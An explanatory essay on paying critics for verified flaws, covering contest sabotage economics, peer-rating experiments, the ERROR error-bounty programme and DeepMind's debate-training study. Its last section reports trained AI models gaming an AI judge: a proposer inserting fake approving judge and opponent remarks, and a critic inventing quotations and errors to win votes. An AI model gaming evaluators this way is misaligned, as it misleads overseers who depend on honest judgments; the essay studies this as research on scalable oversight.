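# Paying critics for verified flaws rather than for defeating rival plans

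## How a critic's pay shapes what it reports

Someone choosing among competing plans can pay critics for verified flaws. A critic then earns money only after a test, a judge's ruling or the plan's own outcome has shown that the reported flaw is real. Software companies do this when they pay outsiders who find security holes. Elections and public tenders rely on competitors, who point out each other's weaknesses because they want to win.

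A proposer is a person or AI system that puts forward a plan, an answer or a product. A critic reports flaws in a proposal and may also have a competing plan. The selector hears the critics and then chooses among the proposals. The selection prize is whatever a proposer gains when the selector picks its plan, such as a contract, an office or a grant.

### Proposers and critics in Drexler's open agency model

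The AI version of this set-up comes from Eric Drexler, who described an "open agency model" in essays of 2022 and 2023. Generative systems produce many different proposals on request, and most are discarded. Diverse critics help to choose among the rest, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while other systems monitor the results. Drexler was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single powerful agent that plans internally and then acts. He had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. The model describes "roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so one very capable AI model could fill all of them.

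The AI systems might cover for one another. Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists conditions that make collusion fragile: there are many actors, they have different histories and objectives, they communicate through narrow channels, and the collusion fails unless everyone joins it. If there are several independent critics, any one of them might report a flaw that the others hide. Drexler expects competing proposers and critics to end up with opposed objectives more or less by default.

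Drexler assigns the roles but leaves open how to reward the critics. Opposed objectives do not by themselves make critics honest. A critic whose objective is to see a plan fail can achieve it by exposing a real flaw or by inventing one, and a critic that gains little either way may not report anything.

The cheapest critics are usually the other proposers. They have already worked on the problem, have probably tried and dropped some of the approaches their rivals adopted, and will read a rival's plan without being paid. Their comments are suspect because they want their own plan to win. This leads to smears, which are accusations made to hurt a rival whether or not they are true, and to silence, which is withholding a real flaw because the critic gains nothing by reporting it.

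Economists class the smear as a form of sabotage, meaning a deliberate and costly act that lowers a rival's chance of winning a contest. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys research on sabotage in settings from promotion tournaments to judo. In one experiment it describes, by Carpenter and colleagues, competitors rated each other's performance and marked it down, which weakened everyone's incentive to work. The survey also notes that a politician who exposes an opponent's lies is committing sabotage under this definition, yet the public benefits because voters learn something and politicians gain less by lying. The selection prize rewards any accusation that the selector believes, whether it is true or false.

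### Three ways to reward a critic

The arrangements that matter here differ only in what the critic can earn.

- Prize only: proposers criticise one another and earn nothing but the selection prize.
- Prize plus bounty: proposers still compete for the prize, but they can also earn a flaw bounty, which is a payment made only for a reported flaw that has passed confirmation. Confirmation is the step that establishes that the flaw is real.
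- Separation: the critic can earn the bounty and nothing else. Its pay does not depend on whether its own plan, or a client's, wins.

For an AI system, "pay" mostly means reward in training, the score that the training process pushes the system to raise. Debate, a training method that rewards AI critics for beating the proposer in front of a judge, is close to the prize-only arrangement. Separation is also a matter of rewards and not of hardware. Since Drexler's roles can share one underlying model, a critic might be a copy of the proposer and still count as separate, provided that nothing it earns depends on the fate of the plan. (Whether a copy would go easy on its twin for some other reason is a further question.)

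### A worked example

Suppose that n plans compete for a prize worth V. Each has the same chance of winning, and the selector drops a plan once it believes a report of a serious flaw in it. A proposer can expect V/n at the start. With one rival gone it can expect V/(n − 1). The gain from removing one rival is therefore

V/(n − 1) − V/n = V/(n(n − 1)).

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 90 and that finding a flaw and writing it up costs a critic 5.

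| Plans in the running | Critic's gain from removing one rival | Gain after the cost of 5 | Gain to the other remaining proposers, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1 | −4 | 8 |

With two plans, the critic spends 5 to gain 45. With ten, it would spend 5 to gain 1, so it doesn't report the flaw, even though the flaw would do just as much harm. The gain is small because the dropped plan's expected share of 9 is split equally among the nine remaining proposers, eight of whom did no work. This is the free-rider problem, and it means that none of the nine reports the flaw, although together they would gain 9 from a report that costs 5.

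Proposers can stop reporting flaws at a smaller number of plans than the table suggests. With four plans, the gain from a report (7.5) still exceeds its cost (5), but each of the three remaining proposers would prefer that someone else made it. A proposer who sees more than a one-in-three chance that another will report the flaw does better to wait.

Konrad first made this argument about lobbying contests in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000), and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. The logic is hard to fault, but as late as 2015 Chowdhury and Gürtler noted that little evidence existed on how the number of contestants affects sabotage.

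Some evidence comes from elections. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023), Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari ran a field experiment during the 2015 race for mayor in the Italian town of Cava de' Tirreni, where an incumbent faced two main challengers. Volunteers for one challenger canvassed a third of the 55 precincts with a positive message and another third with an attack on the incumbent, and left the rest alone. The attack raised the vote share of the other challenger, who had no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points. The researchers then ran a fictitious election in an online survey, so that ideology and tactical voting could not interfere. When one challenger attacked the incumbent there, the other challenger gained 17.1 points, the incumbent was hardly hurt, and the attacker lost support.

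The survey result is consistent with the free-rider argument but worse for the accuser, which ended up worse off than if it had kept quiet. In the arithmetic above, it shares equally in the gains. Campaign messages are not verified defects, though, and much of the bystander's gain in the survey came from voters turning against the accuser, which the arithmetic ignores.

This creates some tension in Drexler's scheme. He wants many actors because a large conspiracy is hard to hold together. But if the critics are also the proposers and earn only the prize, having more of them reduces what each gains by reporting a flaw, so ten AI proposers could all leave a flaw unmentioned without conspiring.

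### What a smear is worth

Suppose a proposer finds no flaw and invents one, and the selector believes it 30% of the time. The expected gain from the lie is 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 with two plans competing, but only 0.3 with ten. As the number of plans grows, the proposer's incentive therefore shifts from inventing flaws to staying silent.

The reassurance about large fields depends on each proposer accusing only one rival at a time. If inventing accusations takes almost no effort, a proposer among ten can accuse all nine others. If the selector believes each charge independently 30% of the time, the accuser's expected prize rises from 9 to almost 12.9. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, which Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, the size of a tournament made no difference to sabotage. This fits, because each act of sabotage in the experiment damaged every opponent at once, so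 no opponent could free-ride on it.

When plans have unequal chances of being adopted, an outsider gains most by removing the favourite. Suppose three plans have chances of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the survivors keep their relative chances when one drops out. An outsider then gains 27 by removing the favourite and only 4.5 by removing the other outsider. With a cost of 5, it will look for flaws in the favourite and ignore those in the other outsider. That may suit the selector, since the favourite is the plan it is most likely to adopt. But smearing the favourite is also worth more. A false charge that the selector believes 30% of the time is worth 8.1 against the favourite and 1.35 against the other outsider. Most of the research that Chowdhury and Gürtler survey concludes that the ablest contestants attract the most sabotage, and some of it suggests that able people respond by staying out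 of the contest or by holding back early to avoid taking the lead.

### Adding a bounty

A flaw bounty of 20 gives critics a reason to report flaws they would otherwise keep quiet about. Among ten plans, a critic who finds a flaw that is sure to be confirmed now gets 1 + 20 − 5 = 16 for reporting it. The number of plans hardly matters any more, because free riders cannot collect the bounty.

A bounty for verified flaws does not remove the incentive to invent flaws in a rival plan. An invented flaw earns no bounty, but in a two-plan race it still earns the critic 13.5 through the selection prize, because it makes the selector doubt the rival plan. The direct remedy is to withhold unconfirmed claims from the selector, so that a false charge that fails confirmation earns nothing. The choice then has to wait for the checks, and the selector won't learn of real flaws that nobody can confirm in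 time.

The payer can also charge critics for false reports. To deter a false report, the charge has to exceed 13.5 if the payer always catches the lie eventually, and 27 if the payer catches it half the time. Economists have also suggested shrinking the prize. If V is 30 instead of 90, the same false report is worth only 4.5 to the critic. But a smaller prize gives proposers less reason to produce a good plan, which is why Chowdhury and Gürtler treat this remedy as a disadvantage for the contest's organiser.

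A prize plus a bounty also gives proposers a reason not to report flaws that their plans share. Suppose both plans in a two-plan race rest on the same mistaken assumption. A proposer who reports it earns 20 but puts its own expected prize of 45 at risk, so it will probably say nothing. Its rival has the same incentive.

Separation removes both problems, because the critic has no plan to promote or protect. Some rivalry may remain, though. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which participants received a fixed wage, so they earned nothing extra by beating the others. When participants learned how they ranked and could damage each other's results, they spent resources to do so. Critics who care about their standing might behave the same way toward proposers or one another.

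### When a separated critic reports

For a critic under separation who has spotted a possible flaw, the decision comes down to one inequality. The critic gains by reporting when

t·b − (1 − t)·d − c > s.

- t is the chance that the report passes confirmation.
- b is the bounty for a confirmed flaw.
- d is the charge for a false report, one that fails confirmation. It may be a fine, lost points or a lost reputation.
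- c is the cost of reporting: reproducing the flaw, writing it up, answering questions about it.
- s is what the critic gets for saying that nothing is wrong.

On the left is the average payoff from speaking, and on the right the payoff from keeping quiet. Solving for t gives the confidence that a critic needs before it pays to report:

t > (s + c + d)/(b + d).

| Bounty b | Charge d | Cost c | Pay for silence s | Confidence needed |
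| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any above 0% |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 | never reports |

If critics can write reports without effort and aren't charged for wrong ones, every guess is worth submitting, and the payer gets too many false reports to handle. This matters more as AI systems make it easier to write something that looks like a report. A charge for wrong reports, like the one DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge imposed on automated bug-finding systems, screens out guesses but also honest doubts. At a charge of 40, a critic who thinks a plan is 70% likely to have a fatal flaw won't report it, even though the selector would surely want to know if the flaw would be catastrophic.

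The term t is the most troublesome because it is the chance that a flaw is confirmed, not the chance that it is real. A real flaw that the payer cannot reproduce has a low t, so critics will learn not to report such flaws, while a false claim that can fool the judge has a high t. With a bounty of 20, a charge of 10 and negligible costs, fabricating flaws is profitable once the judge accepts more than one fabrication in three. The critic has no rival to hurt, but a fabricated flaw may harm the proposer just as much as a rival's smear would. If the payer rewards only the first report of each flaw, t must also account for the chance that another critic reported it earlier.

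A bounty helps only if it exceeds s, the pay for silence, which is often not an explicit payment. A consultant whom the proposer hires, and may hire again, has a large s even if nobody mentions it. So does a critic who takes a bribe. In the two-plan race, the owner of a flawed plan stands to lose 45 if the flaw comes out, so it can offer a bribe well above a bounty of 20. The standard objection to checking AI systems against one another is that sufficiently capable systems would see more to gain from cooperating than from informing on each other. This amounts to claiming that s is very large. Drexler's conditions against collusion are attempts to keep it small.

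The inequality also applies only once the critic suspects a flaw. Before that, the critic has to decide whether to search. If one plan in ten has a flaw, and a search costs 5 and always finds it, a bounty of 20 returns only 2 per search on average, so nobody searches. The bounty would have to exceed 50. As proposers improve and flaws become rarer, the bounty has to grow, unless the payer also rewards honest searches that find nothing. But a critic can collect that reward by reporting that nothing is wrong without having searched.

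How any particular scheme behaves depends, then, on the answers to four questions:

- Who pays the critic, and does the same party gain when the critic finds nothing?
- What confirms a flaw, how often does that step go wrong, and does it come before or after the selector chooses?
- What does a false report cost the person who makes it?
- What rivalry is left between the critic and the proposers, or among the critics themselves?

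## Reviewers in competition, and bounties for errors in papers

Outside a laboratory it is hard to tell a smear from honest criticism, because there is rarely an independent record of how good the rival's work was. Two experiments created such a record by having outsiders with nothing at stake judge the same work that people had judged as competitors.

### Workers who rate their rivals

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, a 2007 working paper that the American Economic Review published in revised form in 2010, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid 160 students to prepare letters for half an hour. For each one, a student filled in a form letter, printed it, put it in an envelope and addressed the envelope by hand, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

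The students worked in groups of eight. When time was up, each of them counted the envelopes in the other seven boxes, opened one from each box at random and rated its quality between 0 and 1. An experimenter did the same. A letter carrier from the US Postal Service, who had no stake in the outcome, then counted all the envelopes and judged whether they could be delivered. The researchers took the carrier's verdict as the truth and measured sabotage as how far a student's rating of a rival fell below it.

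Every student earned a dollar per envelope, multiplied by its quality rating. The researchers varied whether the best producer in the room also won a $25 bonus, and whether the other students' ratings counted towards pay or only the experimenter's. Without the bonus, counting the other students' ratings made no detectable difference, so the researchers merged those two groups.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by the other students | Gap |
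| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| Bonus, rivals' ratings don't count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| Bonus, rivals' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

Without a bonus, the students rated one another slightly generously, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When their ratings helped decide who won a bonus, they rated each other's output about a fifth below the carrier's figure.

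About half of that shortfall also appeared in the middle row, where students gained nothing by marking a rival down. The statistical evidence for this gap is weaker, but it suggests that rivalry alone biases people's judgement. The researchers think this bias may be an emotional reaction to competition. If so, making a critic's pay independent of its ratings won't remove all the bias while the critic still has its own entry in the competition.

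The students distorted quality ratings more readily than counts. A low mark for handwriting is easier to pass off as an opinion than a false count. They undercounted systematically only when their ratings affected the bonus and the rival had produced more than they had. They then reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as three, on average. They rated quality too low even for rivals with the same output, by about 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale when ratings affected the bonus and by about 0.10 when they didn't.

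When ratings affected the bonus, students could best serve their own interests by reporting, anonymously, that all seven rivals had produced nothing. But only 9 of roughly 280 counts in that group were zero, and nearly half were exactly right. A critic that cared only about the prize might behave considerably worse than students competing for $25.

The threat of sabotage also reduced output. With the bonus in place, students completed about 2.5 fewer envelopes when rivals' ratings counted than when they didn't. Only 60% of the students in that group said they had expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Once the researchers controlled for this expectation, the drop in output relative to the no-bonus groups disappeared. But they asked about it after the work was over, so some students may have been making excuses for low output during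 the half-hour.

### Artists who review one another

*Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) used a task with no right answer, whereas the envelope task had something close to one. The study's 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice, much as scientists submit papers to journals. In every round, each participant also scored three other people's images from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators.

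In one condition every displayed image earned a fixed sum, and in the other the artists whose images were displayed shared the reward. If five images would otherwise be displayed, keeping one out raises the other four artists' shares from a fifth to a quarter each. A reviewer loses nothing by giving a low score, so no one has a reason to leave it to others.

A reviewer competed directly with an artist only when both had submitted to the same exhibition. In *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation), Balietti writes that a consistent number of reviewers deliberately marked down images that competed with their own, and that this reduced agreement among reviewers. He gives no figure for the size of the markdown.

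The researchers also asked 620 people recruited online to rate the images. By these ratings, reviewers in the competitive condition rejected many more good images, and reviewers in the other condition accepted more poor ones. Competition did make the images more varied and innovative, which is a reason to keep the prize for the people who make things and have others do the judging. But the leniency in the other condition suggests that a judge with nothing to gain from finding fault may not look very hard for it.

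### How ERROR pays for mistakes

Journals don't pay their reviewers and usually don't name them on the published paper, so reviewers get almost no reward for a careful review. The psychologist Ruben Arslan once put an anonymous form online for people to report mistakes in his own work. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that it brought in only one report, but a good one that led to a published erratum.

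In February 2024 Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey launched ERROR, a programme that pays researchers to find mistakes in published papers, mainly in psychology. It is based at the University of Bern and borrows the idea from the software industry. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), Elson illustrates the need for it with a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policy in Europe. Three years after it appeared, a PhD student trying to reproduce its results for a class assignment found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it should have included.

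The ERROR team picks the papers. It looks for highly cited work published since 2015 in respected journals, asks the authors for permission, and finds a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Its payments, in Swiss francs, are as follows:

| Who | For what | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, with more for serious ones | up to 2,500 |
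| Authors | Answering questions and supplying data | 250 |
| Authors | A result of only minor errors, or none | 250 more |

The fixed fee rewards a search that finds nothing, and the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to search properly.

ERROR relies on another researcher, called a recommender, to confirm errors. The reviewer writes a report, the authors can reply, and the recommender decides how serious the errors are and what should be done about them. ERROR then publishes the documents. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, participating authors commit to acting on the recommendations, but only the journal can correct the paper.

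For the first review, published in May 2024, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Poldrack checked a tenth of the earlier studies surveyed in the paper and found miscopied values, a coding mistake in a figure and some studies that Wessel had overlooked. None of these problems changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. He told The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he had taken the errors to the journal's editor, who decided that they did not warrant a correction. According to Nature, Wessel also ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

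### From a claim to a ruling

The most serious case so far concerns a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on police killings in the United States. They reported that police used lethal force disproportionately against Black people in regions where White residents showed more implicit prejudice and stereotyping, and that major demographic differences did not explain the link. They measured both with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task.

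Will Lowe, the reviewer, objected to the paper's outcome measure, which was a difference between two proportions. He argued that subtracting one from the other did not properly adjust for how many Black people lived in each region. As an invented example, suppose the outcome is the Black share of police killings minus the Black share of the population. In one region Black people make up 5% of residents and 10% of those killed, and in another they make up 20% and 40%. Black people are over-represented by a factor of two in both regions, but the difference is 5 points in the first and 20 in the second. Anything more common where more Black people live will then seem to predict disproportionate force.

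According to *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, prejudice scores were not significantly linked to killings in a model that accounted better for the size of the Black population. The link between killings and a second test, which measures whether people associate Black people with weapons, remained. The recommender ruled that the 2018 paper contained a major error affecting a core conclusion. The authors were to acknowledge the error in future discussions of the work and ask the journal for a correction.

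ERROR (2025) announced the ruling that January, and Hehman publicised it himself. Under the scale above, Lowe would receive his fee and a bonus towards the top of the range, since the largest bonuses are for errors that lead to major corrections or retractions. The authors would receive 250 francs and lose the other 250.

By contrast, Florian Pargent's review of a paper on romantic attraction, by Samantha Joel and colleagues, led to a verdict of minor errors. Pargent reran the analysis and found small slips, such as a reported 38 predictors where there were 40. He also objected, more substantially, that some of the estimates made the predictions look better than they were. The recommender, in *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, still reached that verdict because Joel and colleagues had also tested their models on an independent sample, and their conclusions rested on that test. If they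 had published only the first estimates, the objection might have changed readers' conclusions.

By July 2025 ERROR had published four full reviews, and only the one on Hehman's paper had found a major error. Elson gave these figures in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and said that the team still intended to publish about 100 over four years, which would require roughly one every two weeks. The project set out to estimate how many papers contain serious errors and whether paying to find them is worth the money, but four reviews give very little evidence on either question.

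### What changes for the critic

An ERROR reviewer has no competing paper, and so lacks the motive that made students mark down each other's envelopes. The reviewer still has a smaller motive to exaggerate a moderate problem, because the bonus grows with the severity of the error. The authors would rather the error were judged trivial, mostly for the sake of their reputation, since only 250 francs depend on it, and the recommender hears from both sides.

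How well this works depends on the kind of mistake. Carpenter and colleagues made a small one in their working paper. They calculate that the $25 bonus pays for itself only if an envelope sells for at least $3.57, but their own figures, 34.368 divided by 9.368, give $3.67. Anyone can check this with a calculator, and nothing else in the paper depends on it. Rerunning code can settle many other claims in the same way. But people can agree that an error exists and still disagree about whether it matters. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted their mistakes and still maintain that their overall conclusion is sound. ERROR bases its bonus on severity, which is the part of the judgement that leaves most room for bias, as quality was for the envelope counters.

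The recommender works for the programme that pays the bonus. A budget of 250,000 francs for 100 papers comes to 2,500 each, which a single maximum bonus would use up, so ERROR can't afford many major errors. But ERROR also wants funders to support error checking, which gives it some interest in finding them. There is no sign that either incentive has affected a ruling, and outsiders can check ERROR's reasoning because it publishes the reports and the authors' replies.

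Some reviewers may still stay silent because those with the necessary technical skills are often PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, and criticising an established scientist could damage their careers. A bonus of up to 2,500 francs may not be enough to offset that risk. Hussey told Nature that the team was "acutely aware of the power dynamics" and was trying to match reviewers and authors accordingly. Requiring reviewers to have no conflict of interest reduces the risk of smears but doesn't remove it, since the people best able to check a paper usually work in the same field as its authors.

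### Consent and collusion

The need for authors' consent probably distorts the results more than any of this. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but had received consent to review only 17, about one in eight. Most of the other authors never answered. Some no longer had the data, or said they could not legally share it. Careful authors with tidy files are presumably more likely to agree, in which case the programme examines the papers that least need it, and any error rate it calculates will be too low.

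Elson accepts that many highly cited papers will go unexamined. He defends the consent rule by arguing that reviewers often can't do the work without data and code that only the authors have, and that researchers would be less willing to tolerate the project without the rule. Authors who consent still can't veto the findings, as the ruling on Hehman's paper shows. But a critic can't earn the bounty by proving a flaw in a paper if its authors haven't agreed to a review.

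A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that an author could commit fraud by making a mistake on purpose, alerting a friend and splitting the bounty. One of the project's leaders replied that they had not considered this but thought it unlikely, and that authors may not nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The first review came close to breaking the rule on nominations, because Wessel knew Elson from college and they discussed which of Wessel's papers to use. Elson added that ERROR reviews only influential papers, so a cheat would have to plant an error, hope that the paper became widely cited and wait years for a few thousand francs.

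The reader answered that the scheme might later spread to very recent papers or to review before publication. The team has considered checking preprints, which researchers post before a journal accepts them. A cheat would then have a much shorter wait, and the rules on nominations would have to be the main protection against cheating.

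## AI critics rewarded for beating the proposer

ERROR reviews only a few papers a year, so it can ask a researcher to rule on each dispute. Training an AI critic requires a ruling on every attempt the critic makes, which is more than people can supply, so developers use another AI model as the judge.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less able judge. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend, so that training would favour honesty. Arnesen, Rein and Michael argue in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that competition should drive the models to find and explain subtle flaws that a weaker judge would miss, provided the models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them.

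There are good reasons to pay critics for victory. The payer needs no answer key, so debate could work for open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, where nobody can look up the right answer. Each proposal has a single critic, so critics can't free-ride on each other's work. The proposer also has a reason to expose false charges, because it loses its reward if the judge believes one.

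### How DeepMind split the reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Each round of training had three steps:

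1. The proposer, which the researchers call the generator, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.

The proposer earns r, its share of the eight votes, and the critic earns 1 − r. If the proposer gets six votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

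A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic and learned from both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that rate but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

Suppose the proposer's answer is right and the judge would accept it unanimously. A critic that honestly confirms the answer earns nothing. A false objection earns 0.125 if it wins over one vote in eight and nothing if it wins over none, so the critic never loses by objecting. In the earlier inequality, the penalty for a false report and the reward for confirming a sound solution are both zero.

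Rewarding the critic for beating the proposer also becomes a worse incentive as the proposer improves. Once three-quarters of the proposer's answers are right, the critic can earn its reward honestly on only a quarter of its assignments. On the rest, it gets no reward unless it misleads the judge.

### What the critic did for the proposer

For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer against the same judge without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

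One of these solutions was to a problem in which a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day while a secretary types from the top. We know only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and is typed first. The right answer is 704, since letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already. The proposer also described an opponent who could find no flaw and a judge who found the logic clean, and added "Easy win." The actual judge accepted the solution.

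Kenton and colleagues measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones scores 0.73. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, the score drops to 0.34. The judge's accuracy falls only from 90% to 79%, because most of the answers are right.

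In the DeepMind runs the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The proposer's accuracy also peaked slightly higher:

| Where the proposer's reward came from | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The gain was only two points, and the comparison rests on three training runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. The researchers put the probability that debate really peaks higher at 99.9%, but they admit that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

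The researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has started to fall, so can't stop training at the right moment. But training is slower, because only half of each batch teaches the proposer to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions and giving a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This is a selection prize with no critic, and the proposer learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

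### What the critic learned

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, so this is some evidence that a critic won't necessarily go easy on solutions from the same model if the reward discourages leniency.

In their default prompt, the researchers asked the critic to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. They told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. In another prompt, they asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution and told it not to suggest that the solution was right. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts because the reward had made the instructions irrelevant.

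Some of what the critic learned was useful. In one problem, the proposer had to minimise an expression and chose a point where the variables could not take real values. Within its 100-word limit, the critic explained that the relevant cubic equation has only one real root there, not the three required. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer.

The critic also learned to nitpick. It complained that one problem didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. In another case, the proposer had correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms. The critic claimed there was an "outcome-changing error" and accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge could do the mathematics itself, so it checked that case and rejected the charge.

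The researchers then took away much of that ability by turning off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easy to sway, and the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. Its valid points were nearly always that the proposer had copied something wrongly.

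### Why the researchers limited the critic's words

In early experiments the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. This is expected, because if every solution loses, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

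The remedy was to limit the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and deduct from its reward for each word over the limit. Its private reasoning could still be any length. Training was then stable, and accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restrains it.

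The word limit also applies to honest critics. A subtle error in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it within the limit is better off with a short, emphatic objection. The limit was also matched to a particular judge's weakness, and it won't help with a judge that is easily impressed by confident one-liners.

Another group's experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to DeepMind's models. According to Kenton and colleagues, that group also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker AI judge, and the proposer became more accurate. But the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training. The starting model had already almost mastered the problems, so the critic had fewer real errors to find, which may have encouraged spurious critiques.

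### Whether it matters that the critic lies

Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if the critic lies. They say the protocol is still working correctly, because the aim is a proposer whose solutions survive the harshest attack. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and throws the critique away. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the best available case regardless of guilt, although its job is closer to a prosecutor's. They were still disappointed by how many of the attacks were silly, with capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

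The critic's lies may do the proposer little harm if they cost right and wrong answers the same number of votes. If a right answer would get seven of the eight votes and a wrong one three, and the critic's rhetoric takes two votes from each, they get five and one. The right answer still earns four more votes, and this difference teaches the proposer to prefer it. Lies do damage when they hurt right answers more than wrong ones, or when the critic becomes so persuasive that neither gets any votes.

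One experiment fits this account. The researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer by giving wrong answers and the critic by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. At first the proposer obeyed, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). After training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, since that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which its reward encouraged, and the judge kept accepting them. The judge's verdicts were worse than in the ordinary debate, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level.

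A selector choosing between plans is in a different position because it acts on each verdict, so an unfair attack that loses a good plan two votes may also lose it the contract. Drexler's critics advise on live decisions, where it isn't enough for good plans to do better than bad ones on average over thousands of rounds. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do suggest running full debates after training to catch bad behaviour by an AI system in use, and the critic's habits would matter a great deal there.

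Debate assumes that both sides are trying to win. If the two AI systems already shared an interest in fooling the judge, they could collude. Debate training is meant to start before models are misaligned enough to do this.

### What happened when the proposer could answer back

In the basic format, the critic speaks last. It can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every objection. The researchers therefore tried adding a rebuttal, in which the proposer replies to the critique before the judge votes. This is the most direct test of the claim that an opponent will expose misleading criticism.

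Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage because that judge was already performing well. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. The rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In one of these debates, the critic had no error to point to, so it urged the judge to look carefully at a step involving a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for the proposer.

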